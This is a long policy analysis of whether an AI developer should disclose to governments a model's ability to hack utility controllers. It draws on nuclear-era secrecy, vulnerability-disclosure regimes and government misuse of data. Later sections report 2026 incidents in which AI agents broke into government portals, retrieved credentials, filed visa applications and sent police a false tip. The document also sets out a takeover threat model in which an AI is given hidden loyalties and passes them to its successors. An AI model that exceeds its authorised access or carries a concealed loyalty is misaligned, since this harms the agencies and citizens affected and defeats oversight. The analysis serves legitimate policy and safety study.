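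Several things had changed since Joliot-Curie's refusal. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. The main foreign competitors had already stopped publishing, so an American who withheld a paper was less likely to lose credit to a rival. Breit also promised to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Most importantly, a few editors handled nearly every significant physics paper in the country. AI developers have no equivalent, and Tarn's competitors can release a model from their own servers without asking anyone.

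Journals kept some of these findings secret for years. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium in the winter of 1940–41 and sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*. The letters appeared only after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's book. According to APS News (2024), the journal's editor, John Tate, gave the president of the American Physical Society a list of 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics, including Seaborg's, and the chance to stop their publication.

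### Did the hidden graphite figure mislead Germany?

The most consequential secret may have been Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding, in the spring of 1940, that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few neutrons. This mattered because a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram later took Szilard's side and Fermi complied.

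In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured graphite and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. German researchers turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, and never had enough of it. Weart argues that if Fermi had published his graphite measurement, the course of the war might conceivably have been different. Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), is more doubtful. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle had told the German army that impurities were distorting the measurements. Walker says the army understood that very pure graphite might work, but judged it more expensive than heavy water from Norway. In that case, the Germans would have learned much less from the American figure than Weart supposes.

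Secrecy about carbon also misled friendly scientists. French physicists who had escaped to England were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and considered carbon an unlikely choice. Similarly, a developer that hides how an attack works may leave an honest competitor or a civilian agency preparing for the wrong attack.

Several groups reached the important results independently, though at very different speeds.

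| Finding | Who had it first | When others had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | Paris and Columbia, March 1939 | The same month |
| A reactor can work with a suitable moderator | Groups in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union, from June 1939 | All of them by about February 1940 |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Columbia, spring 1940 | The main German measurement gave the wrong answer in January 1941 |
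| A reactor can make material for a bomb | Turner, May 1940 | Weizsäcker reached nearly the same idea in Germany in July; a British physicist suggested it by December |
| A bomb needs only a feasible amount of uranium-235 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, spring 1940 | American officials accepted it in 1941, after the British told them |

Ideas that followed from published work stayed exclusive for a few months at most. The carbon result stayed exclusive longer because it depended on a delicate measurement with unusually pure material. Tarn's discovery that a model can take over a controller is more like the first kind, since anyone with a similar model and a replica of the controller can try it. If the attack depended on an unusual method of directing the model, Tarn could expect that method to stay secret longer.

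### What Flerov noticed in the journals

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had worked on fission before the war, was an air force lieutenant in 1941–42. The encyclopedia article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he used spare moments to look for new research on uranium. Foreign journals had regularly printed such papers before the war, but now he found none. He inferred that other countries had made the subject secret because they were trying to build a bomb. He wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of science at the State Defence Committee, and to Stalin.

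Historians can't be sure how much the letters mattered, because Soviet intelligence had already obtained British reports on the bomb. But Flerov's inference was correct, and he made it from library journals alone. Szilard had reasoned similarly about Germany. In April 1940 he drafted a new letter to Joliot-Curie, citing reports that the Germans were preventing publication on uranium and working in secret, and asking whether the French would now reconsider a pact.

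Breit's committee hid the contents of individual papers, but it was obvious that papers on fission had stopped appearing. Tarn would have the same problem if it had published hacking scores for each of its last five models and left them out for the sixth. To avoid giving itself away, it would have to stop publishing the scores before it had anything to hide, or publish false ones, which would be deception and not just withholding.

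### They went to their own governments

In March 1939, while the Columbia physicists were arguing about publication, Eugene Wigner told them that the matter was too serious for them to handle alone and that they had to inform the government. Pegram telephoned the Navy Department, and Fermi went to Washington to explain. The navy asked him to keep it informed. According to *The Intellectual Migration*, a navy adviser then telephoned an American physicist to ask whether Fermi was a fascist.

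That summer Szilard and Wigner wanted Albert Einstein to warn Belgium against selling uranium from the Congo to Germany. Wigner insisted on giving the State Department a chance to object before they approached a foreign government. Their plan developed into the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Roosevelt set up a uranium committee, which promised $6,000 for materials. When progress stalled, Szilard sent his reactor paper to the *Physical Review* and arranged for Einstein to tell the White House that it would appear unless the government asked Szilard to withhold it and took some action. He threatened to publish to make his government pay attention, which is nearly the opposite of hiding a discovery from it.

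Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep secrets from Germany in peacetime, worked with the French armaments ministry once the war began. German physicists told their government about fission's military potential. Even Heisenberg, whose motives remain disputed, told officials that a bomb was possible. This history contains no clear example of a physicist who concealed that potential from his own state.

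Telling the government achieved little at first. Szilard recalled that between June 1939 and the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. By November 1941, officials had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in total, as Smyth records, while the radar laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million dollars. Wellerstein told Grace that Einstein's letter probably made almost no difference to when America built the bomb. The turning point was a 1941 British report that concluded the United States could build one. The chairman of the American uranium committee did not pass the report on, and an emissary had to come from Britain to find out what had happened to it.

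This history shows that a developer that reports a danger cannot assume officials will act, so a government needs staff who understand such reports and have to answer them. Silence would have been a weak restraint too, because the British would still have brought their research to Washington even if Szilard had told nobody there.

### What telling cost the physicists

Once the government took an interest, the physicists began to lose control of the work. In June 1940 the chairman of the uranium committee opened a meeting of its technical advisers by announcing that he would dissolve their group afterwards. He feared that if the research failed, Congress might investigate why officials had spent so much on the advice of people who were not American citizens of long standing. Fermi and Szilard were not citizens, and Wigner had become one only recently. Wigner wrote politely that he would work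 for the government on any defence matter except uranium.

In the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt restricted discussion of general policy on fission research to six people: himself, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, and two scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. None of the physicists who had raised the alarm was in the group. Wellerstein describes control of secrecy passing from individual scientists to journals, then to civilian officials, and finally to the army, which ran the bomb programme from 1942. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the programme, tried that year to have Szilard interned as an enemy alien, but the secretary of war refused.

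The early censors thought secrecy would be temporary, and even the army's planners expected to lift most of it soon after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created a lasting category of "restricted data" for nuclear information. By then, many former project scientists were insisting that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

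Their last attempts to influence the bomb's use failed. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before observers from many countries, and predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race. But a panel of four leading physicists, including Fermi, told officials it could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. The petition went through army channels and reached the War Department on 1 August, while Truman was abroad, and he probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9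 August.

By July 1945 the physicists could no longer withhold anything the army needed, because it already had the plants, the material, the designs and enough willing staff. Tarn would be in a stronger position after reporting, because it could disclose its result and still keep the weights. The lesson of 1945 is that a developer should settle conditions on use while the government still needs something from it. If the physicists had set conditions earlier, those might still have failed in wartime, but a plea after the handover had even less chance.

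The Chicago scientists were right about how long the American monopoly would last. According to CERN Courier, they tried to tell policy makers that the ideas could not stay secret and that many others could build bombs if they had the material. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years. It tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. The main obstacle to building a bomb was industrial. The Americans had spent about $2 billion, mostly on plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. No such obstacle would protect Tarn's secret from a competitor that already has the computers, and a thief who took the weights would need far fewer computers.

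### When any one of five can tell

Szilard's pact failed because one laboratory could end it. The same is true of any secret that several developers share. Suppose five of them know that current models can take over water controllers, and all five would have to stay silent to keep this from the government. If each has a 10% chance of telling, independently of the others, the chance that none does is

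0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

If each of ten developers has a 10% chance of telling, the probability that the secret survives falls to 35%. It also falls over time. If each developer has a 10% chance of telling in any three months, the probability that five developers keep the secret for a year is 0.9²⁰, about 12%. Employees can talk too. If a hundred people know and each has a 1% chance of telling, the probability that the secret survives is 37%.

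Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyse a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several people with good intentions can each take some action alone, and each estimates imperfectly whether it would do more good than harm. The action happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic person, who is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits, decides for everyone.

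For example, suppose that publishing a method would do one unit of net harm, and that each developer's estimate of this has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer will wrongly conclude that publishing is beneficial about 16% of the time. With five equally careful developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 58%.

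Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position be more reluctant to act alone, whether by discussing the decision, deferring to the group, or considering why nobody else has acted. Fermi did something like this when he accepted the majority's wish not to publish, though he thought publication was right. Joliot-Curie did not, and gave the excuse that the news was already out, which Szilard corrected.

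Competitors' silence is not always a reason for Tarn to hesitate to tell its government. The curse makes a harmful action too likely, but if a warning would do good, having five developers who might give it is a safeguard. If each has a 10% chance of giving it, the danger is that nobody does. The paper also considers actions that need everyone's cooperation, where a single person can spoil a good plan. A temporary halt to releases while utilities repair their controllers would be one example. If Tarn really is the only developer that knows, the curse does not apply, but nobody outside the company can correct its directors' judgement.

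The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that developers decide independently. Developers who share a fear of officials may all stay silent, which would make the secret safer than the formula implies. But one developer's disclosure can quickly change the others' minds. When Fermi learned of the first French paper, he immediately wanted to publish everything, because he saw no point in being the last to keep a secret. Szilard replied that the French would have to stop publishing if the Americans kept withholding their own results, since the Americans would be reading French results and giving nothing back. Columbia gave in before his theory could be tested.

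### How quickly rivals catch up

Even if nobody leaks a secret, a competitor may reach the same capability independently. In one well-documented case, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a similar model ten weeks later. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and published both the weights and an account of the training. Other developers had learned much of what they needed to know from OpenAI's announcement, which showed that the approach worked.

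Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so they don't prove that the gap shrank by three quarters, but they do suggest that a developer should plan for a lead measured in months.

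These figures could overstate or understate Tarn's lead. They describe general ability, and an open-weight model with similar scores on standard tests may still be much worse at breaking into a pump controller. They also count from the day a closed model goes on sale, so if Tarn makes its discovery six months before release, an open-weight model with a three-month lag would arrive nine months after the discovery. DeepSeek could also study o1's answers and OpenAI's announcement, but competitors would have no such information about a model Tarn has never mentioned.

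On the other hand, a closed competitor may already be using a model with the same ability internally, where neither Tarn nor Epoch AI can see it. Some recent tests suggest that more than one model has hacking skills. In the Frenos test of industrial attack plans, three of the ten unnamed models did well. The three may share a developer, but it would be unwise for Tarn to count on that.

In the earlier illustration with a 5% chance of state misuse, silence broke even at a lag of five months, or just over a year if Tarn counted the utilities' head start. A three-month lag is too short either way, and a nine-month lag is long enough only if Tarn ignores the head start.

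Tarn would also largely have to guess the lag, because asking competitors whether their models could take over this make of controller would tell them what to test next.

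## Whether governments misuse or lose what they are told

The case for silence also depends on officials being likely to misuse a developer's report or let someone steal it. Software flaws are the best guide to both dangers, because governments have collected them for decades. Governments have used some for spying, passed others to manufacturers to fix, and lost a few to thieves. Courts and official inquiries have proved that governments misused some of the other information companies gave them, and several losses are undisputed. However, most of what people fear about AI either hasn't happened or has happened in secret.

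### How American officials choose between fixing and keeping a flaw

If an NSA analyst found one of Tarn's two flaws independently, the agency could tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for breaking into foreign networks. The US government has had a procedure for this choice since 2010, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the interests at stake. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

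1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies. They have five business days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies disagree, a review board votes.
4. If the board votes to disclose, the agency has seven business days to tell the manufacturer.
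5. If it votes to keep the flaw, it reconsiders every year. If officials learn that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw, the board has one business day to reconsider.

The board that decides whether the government discloses a software flaw or keeps it secret has members from ten agencies, including the CIA and the Departments of Defense, State, Justice and Treasury, Dark Reading reported when the White House released a new charter in November 2017. In *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, lists four groups of interests the board considers: who depends on the product and how badly an attack would hurt them, what spies and police could do with the flaw, how keeping it secret could affect relations with industry, and how it could affect relations with allies. The charter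 favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

Joyce thought that disclosing everything would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because rival states keep secret the flaws they find. He also doubted that fixing the flaws Americans find would close the ones rivals use. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart tested something close to this second claim in a 2017 RAND study of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities. The flaws lasted nearly seven years on average, and outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them in a year. Even at that rate, someone else would find about one in three flaws kept secret for seven years (1 − 0.943⁷ ≈ 34%).

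AI probably makes this worse, because anyone with a similar model can run a similar search. If outsiders had a 50% chance of finding a flaw each year, the flaw would have only a one-in-eight chance of staying secret for three years. Healey and Daniel (President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser) argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the coming surge of AI-found flaws requires changes to the process.

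Officials have said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The only public count is in a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten reconsidered from earlier years. If 39 were 90% of the total, the board would have kept about four, but the document doesn't give the total. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 the manufacturers fixed. A percentage also counts every flaw equally, although the board presumably keeps those most useful for attack.

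The rules protect Tarn less than they seem to. The board reviews flaws found by agencies, their contractors and partner governments, and it is unclear whether that covers a flaw volunteered by an independent company. Agencies can also skip the review for flaws they buy under a nondisclosure agreement. Tarn is not selling anything, but it should check that any confidentiality agreement it signs leaves officials free to tell the manufacturer. Apart from the duty to report to Congress, the process is policy, not law, so a president can change it. Daniel told Zetter (Zero Day) that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, and not in the way the charter required.

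### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that broke into Windows computers through a flaw in the feature that shares files and printers. It worked without anyone clicking anything, so an attacker could use it to move from one machine to the next. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

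In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published one of the tools, EternalBlue, on 14 April. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers also used EternalBlue, in an attack called NotPetya that did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate.

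This is a proven and very expensive loss. It is weaker evidence of misuse, since spying on foreign targets is the NSA's job. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry struck, but the victims had not installed it. Still, far fewer computers would have been exposed if the agency had told Microsoft five years earlier. Tarn's utilities would take longer than most offices to install a fix, so they would have very little time if an agency kept the controller flaws secret until somebody stole them.

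A state can also lose a tool by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have captured the tools during an American attack.

A break-in at CISA in January 2024 resembles Tarn's situation more closely, because it involved information that companies had supplied. Federal law had required chemical plants to describe their weak points to the agency, and hackers got into the system that held those descriptions. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it warned the companies that the hackers might have seen their files.

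The NSA has also told Microsoft about flaws that could have been very useful for spying. In January 2020 it reported an error in how Windows checked digital certificates, which could have let an attacker pass off malicious software as trustworthy. It was the first time the agency had publicly taken credit for such a report. In 2021 it reported four serious flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Outsiders can't tell how many flaws the agency keeps to itself, so these cases show only that it sometimes puts defence first.

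### China's 48 hours

Since 1 September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that provide network products in China to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Few companies can fix a flaw in that time. The rules also forbid anyone to share information about an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

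Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso investigated where the reports go in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American research institute. They found that the ministry shares them with China's national emergency response centre for computer networks. The centre's partners include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage, and a company that has worked for the military. The study thus showed how hackers working for the state could obtain the reports, but it did not trace any particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

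Microsoft went further in its *Digital Defense Report* of November 2022, writing that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-day vulnerabilities and that this probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rule. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. One of the attacks Microsoft listed dated from July 2021, before the rule took effect, and Chinese researchers were already among the best in the world at finding flaws.

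Older evidence makes misuse more plausible. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that China's national database of software flaws, run by the Ministry of State Security, was unusually slow to publish flaws that Chinese hackers were exploiting. The next year, Recorded Future reported that the database's operators had since changed the publication dates, which hid the delays.

The Alibaba case shows what the ministry expects of companies. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a flaw in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of other programs use to record their activity. On 24 November he told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, as security researchers in most countries would have advised. The ministry learned of the flaw from somebody else on 9 December. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended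 Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The penalty was mild, and because Alibaba did not make Log4j, it is unclear whether the 48-hour duty applied at all. But other Chinese companies could see that Alibaba had lost standing with the ministry for telling the maintainer first.

The rule also makes Tarn's safest-looking option, a confidential report to the manufacturer, less safe. If the manufacturer sells its controllers in China, the report may oblige it to tell the Chinese ministry within 48 hours, before any utility has a fix. Tarn should ask the manufacturer whether the rule applies to it before sending the technical details. Tarn could also tell CISA first, so that American utilities can take the controllers off the internet before the 48 hours begin. That would help utilities in other countries only if CISA warned their governments too.

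### Europe's 24 hours

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets an even shorter deadline, but only for flaws that attackers are exploiting. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of such a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other member states where the product is on sale.

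In October 2023 more than 50 security experts, from organisations including Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, signed an open letter against the draft. They objected that dozens of government bodies would hold a running list of unfixed flaws, that hackers would try to steal it, and that intelligence services might use it. They wanted the deadline to start only once a fix was available, and an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack.

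Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline and left out the ban. They did allow a national team to delay forwarding a report when the security risk is too great, and in exceptional cases to give ENISA only limited details at first. It is too early to tell whether the experts were right. The duty is less dangerous than the Chinese rule because it covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about and is using. It would not cover Tarn's two flaws unless somebody started using them.

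### When officials turn information on their own citizens

Tarn's directors might worry more about harm to their fellow citizens than to foreign waterworks. From 1945 to 1975, three American telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. The purpose was foreign intelligence, but in the 1960s the agency began searching its intercepted messages for the names of civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. A Senate inquiry exposed the arrangement in 1975. This is a proven case of a government misusing what companies gave it, and the misuse lasted for years because so few people knew about it.

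Legal limits have since made such misuse easier to discover, but they have not prevented it. In 2023 the government released a court opinion recording more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of intelligence databases, some of which hold messages obtained from American technology companies. One set of searches covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, though the opinion does not show that agents used the results against them. Because the law required audits, officials had to answer for the improper searches.

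Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar fear a much worse abuse, which has not happened. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), their study for the research group Forethought, argues that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. One reason is that a ruler could replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems, which is also the fear behind Anthropic's "many hands" argument. The study gives two more reasons, which are that AI systems could be built with hidden loyalties to a few people and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

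A hidden loyalty could reach an army as follows:

1. A chief executive replaces most of the company's researchers with AI systems that follow the executive's orders.
2. The executive orders them to train a new model that appears to serve its users but secretly serves the executive.
3. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them.
4. The army buys robots and drones that depend on these models. They behave well in every test.
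5. The executive gives the order, and the robots take the capital.

Exclusive access gives a few people abilities nobody else can match. Someone far better at hacking than any defender could take over an army's autonomous weapons without having planted anything in them beforehand. Someone with much better strategic advice than others have could carry out an ordinary coup, or gradually weaken the courts and the legislature. A coup might require control of only part of the army, since some have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

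Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that all of this requires AI far beyond what existed then. AI's hacking skill has advanced quickly since, but no army has replaced its soldiers with machines. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments with hidden triggers make it credible that a model could be given a crude hidden loyalty. A sophisticated loyalty would be much harder to pass undetected through several generations of models. The fear of a coup is therefore supported only by an argument and a few laboratory results.

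Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and that their contracts with governments forbid using the models for one. Independent auditors would have access to each model's internal workings and training data so they could look for hidden loyalties. Security measures would have to restrain even the most senior executives, for example by requiring several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards. Armies would buy AI from several developers, and no one person would command enough military AI to take over a country.

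Under other safeguards, developers would report capabilities even when they use a model only internally. The reports would go to many of their own employees and to officials, expert bodies, and legislators from all major parties. The people who protect critical systems would get access to hacking capabilities first, and several groups would watch them to make sure they repaired flaws instead of exploiting them.

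A determined president or chief executive could remove many of these safeguards. The study responds that would-be usurpers often act only when they have an easy chance, and that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War weakens the second point, since the government could still punish the supplier and turn to a competitor.

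Silence by a developer would affect these dangers differently.

| Danger | Effect of a developer's silence |
|---|---|
| An official gains exclusive access to a capability | Reduces it, until another developer supplies the same thing |
| A head of state replaces staff with obedient AI | Changes little, because this depends on what developers sell and which uses they refuse |
| A company leader gains exclusive access | Makes it worse, because nobody outside knows what the leader has |
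| A company leader plants a hidden loyalty | Makes it worse, because outside auditors don't know which model to examine |
| Someone hacks an army's or a utility's systems | Makes it worse, because defenders don't know what to repair |

A director who keeps a dangerous capability secret for fear that the White House would use it in a coup makes it easier for the company's own leaders to stage one. Secretly telling one official isn't much better, especially if Tarn also hands over the weights, because that official then has exclusive access. Forethought considers it the worst arrangement for a single actor to hold a dangerous capability. Its reasoning therefore supports telling several bodies at once, including the opposition in Congress, without giving any one of them the weights.

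### What agencies have done with Mythos

Agencies' use of Anthropic's Mythos models is the best recent evidence of what a government does with AI that finds software flaws, though most of that evidence comes from anonymous sources. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was one of the unnamed organisations, although its parent department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect power plants and banks, had no access. The NSA, which has the most use for secret flaws, therefore had the model before CISA did.

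The first reported uses were defensive. The NSA scanned its own systems, and eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that it also looked for flaws in Microsoft's software and was impressed by the model's speed. As with EternalBlue, the agency would then have had to choose whether to tell Microsoft about any flaws it found or keep them secret for its own use. Nothing public shows whether it told Microsoft.

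By June, Semafor was describing the NSA as apparently using Mythos for offensive purposes, and Tom's Hardware had covered a claim that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says it was unclear whether the agency had used the model in live operations. These reports don't prove misuse, because Anthropic's terms for military users already permitted offensive cyber operations and, if its engineers were there, the company presumably knew what the agency was doing. But the first reports of offensive use came only about two months after the first reports of defensive use. A developer that gives an intelligence agency a model for defence should expect the agency to consider attacking with it too, unless the contract rules that out.

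The same month, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that testing with Mythos had uncovered flaws in secret government systems. The government could then repair them, but Tarn might hesitate to send a working attack to agencies whose secret systems had such flaws. After these reports, the NSA apparently lost its access, according to Byoviral's *N.S.A. Lost Access to Powerful A.I. Model Amid Anthropic Dispute* (2026). If so, the interruption was probably short, because by July CPO Magazine was citing reports that both the NSA and CISA were using Mythos to search government code and networks for weaknesses.

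Unauthorised users reached Mythos through a private contractor soon after its launch, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). A fair comparison weighs the risk that an agency loses Tarn's report against the risk that Tarn or one of its suppliers loses the model.

Intelligence officials have since sought a larger role. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). According to the law firm Steptoe, the members of Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, include the heads of the NSA, the Department of War and the civilian security agencies, as well as the Treasury Secretary. If Tarn offered its two flaws to Gold Eagle, it should assume that the NSA would learn of them. Experts told Geller (2026,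 *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that officials had oversold the programme, though it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

A case from early December 2026 shows the NSA using AI companies' findings for defence. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to newer encryption, citing discoveries by unnamed AI companies. The NSA also breaks codes, and it might have learned to break the ones it told operators to abandon. Because its warning covered American government systems, it could still use the weaknesses against foreign ones.

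News reports that month also claimed that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had. Such a request would have both protected everyone while they changed their encryption and kept an advantage for the NSA, and the agency could have wanted either. The agencies' own systems also remain targets. In November, DiMolfetta's outlet, Nextgov, reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Hackers who broke into a government system could not steal from it a working attack that Tarn had kept on its own machines.

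## Whether companies can be trusted to decide instead

Officials' record of misusing and losing secrets supports withholding only if developers would decide better. That is hard to check, because nobody outside a company knows about a capability it has hidden. The nearest evidence comes from incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into government systems or misused them, and developers had to decide when to tell those governments.

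When a company is late to warn about an incident, a slow discovery points to weak monitoring, but any delay after the discovery is the company's choice.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the affected government heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| AI agents, possibly OpenAI's, try to hack a US Education Department site | 17 June | Unclear | 25 September, from the research lab Transluce |
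| OpenAI agents use Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Census Bureau sites in unexpected ways | Summer | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI announced it on 25 September |
| Anthropic model files visa applications with the State Department | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | 8 October, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October, from Anthropic |

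### The Medicare portal

In June OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it had trouble finding the figure and broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal to look for it. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

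Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that followed the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September the team emailed a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public. Detection took up to 54 days, and disclosure at least another 29.

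OpenAI later said that it had needed time to investigate so it could give the government a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). That is a good reason for a short delay, since a garbled warning can send officials looking in the wrong place. But the email was only five paragraphs long, as *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes, and one of its assurances seems to have been wrong. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but less than three weeks later it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. If OpenAI had called in August and admitted that it did not yet have a full account, Services Australia could have closed the hole and changed its passwords a month earlier.

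The Australian government was slow too. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and Bot Mutiny dates Services Australia's first request to OpenAI for details to 22 September. OpenAI could have avoided some of this delay by contacting someone senior. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said Altman did not mention the breach.

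OpenAI also decided which incidents were worth reporting. Its agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the data they did download appeared to be public. OpenAI judged that this did not meet its criterion for disclosure. That judgement is defensible if disclosure is meant to report harm done. But the institute might still have wanted to know about the attempt, which could count as a near-miss under the American guidance of October 2026.

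On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and admitted that the company should have responded better, as Bot Mutiny reported in *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry Over Agents' Access* (2026). By then OpenAI had revealed a hack of another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

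### American agencies and the Philadelphia police

The American cases give little support to the idea that OpenAI was more careful with its own government than with Australia's. On 25 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's agents had tampered with websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the SEC, and that the company had found out much later (relayed in Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies*, 2026). OpenAI gave a milder account the same day, saying that its models had read public information on SEC and Census Bureau sites and that it had found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to the SEC's data.

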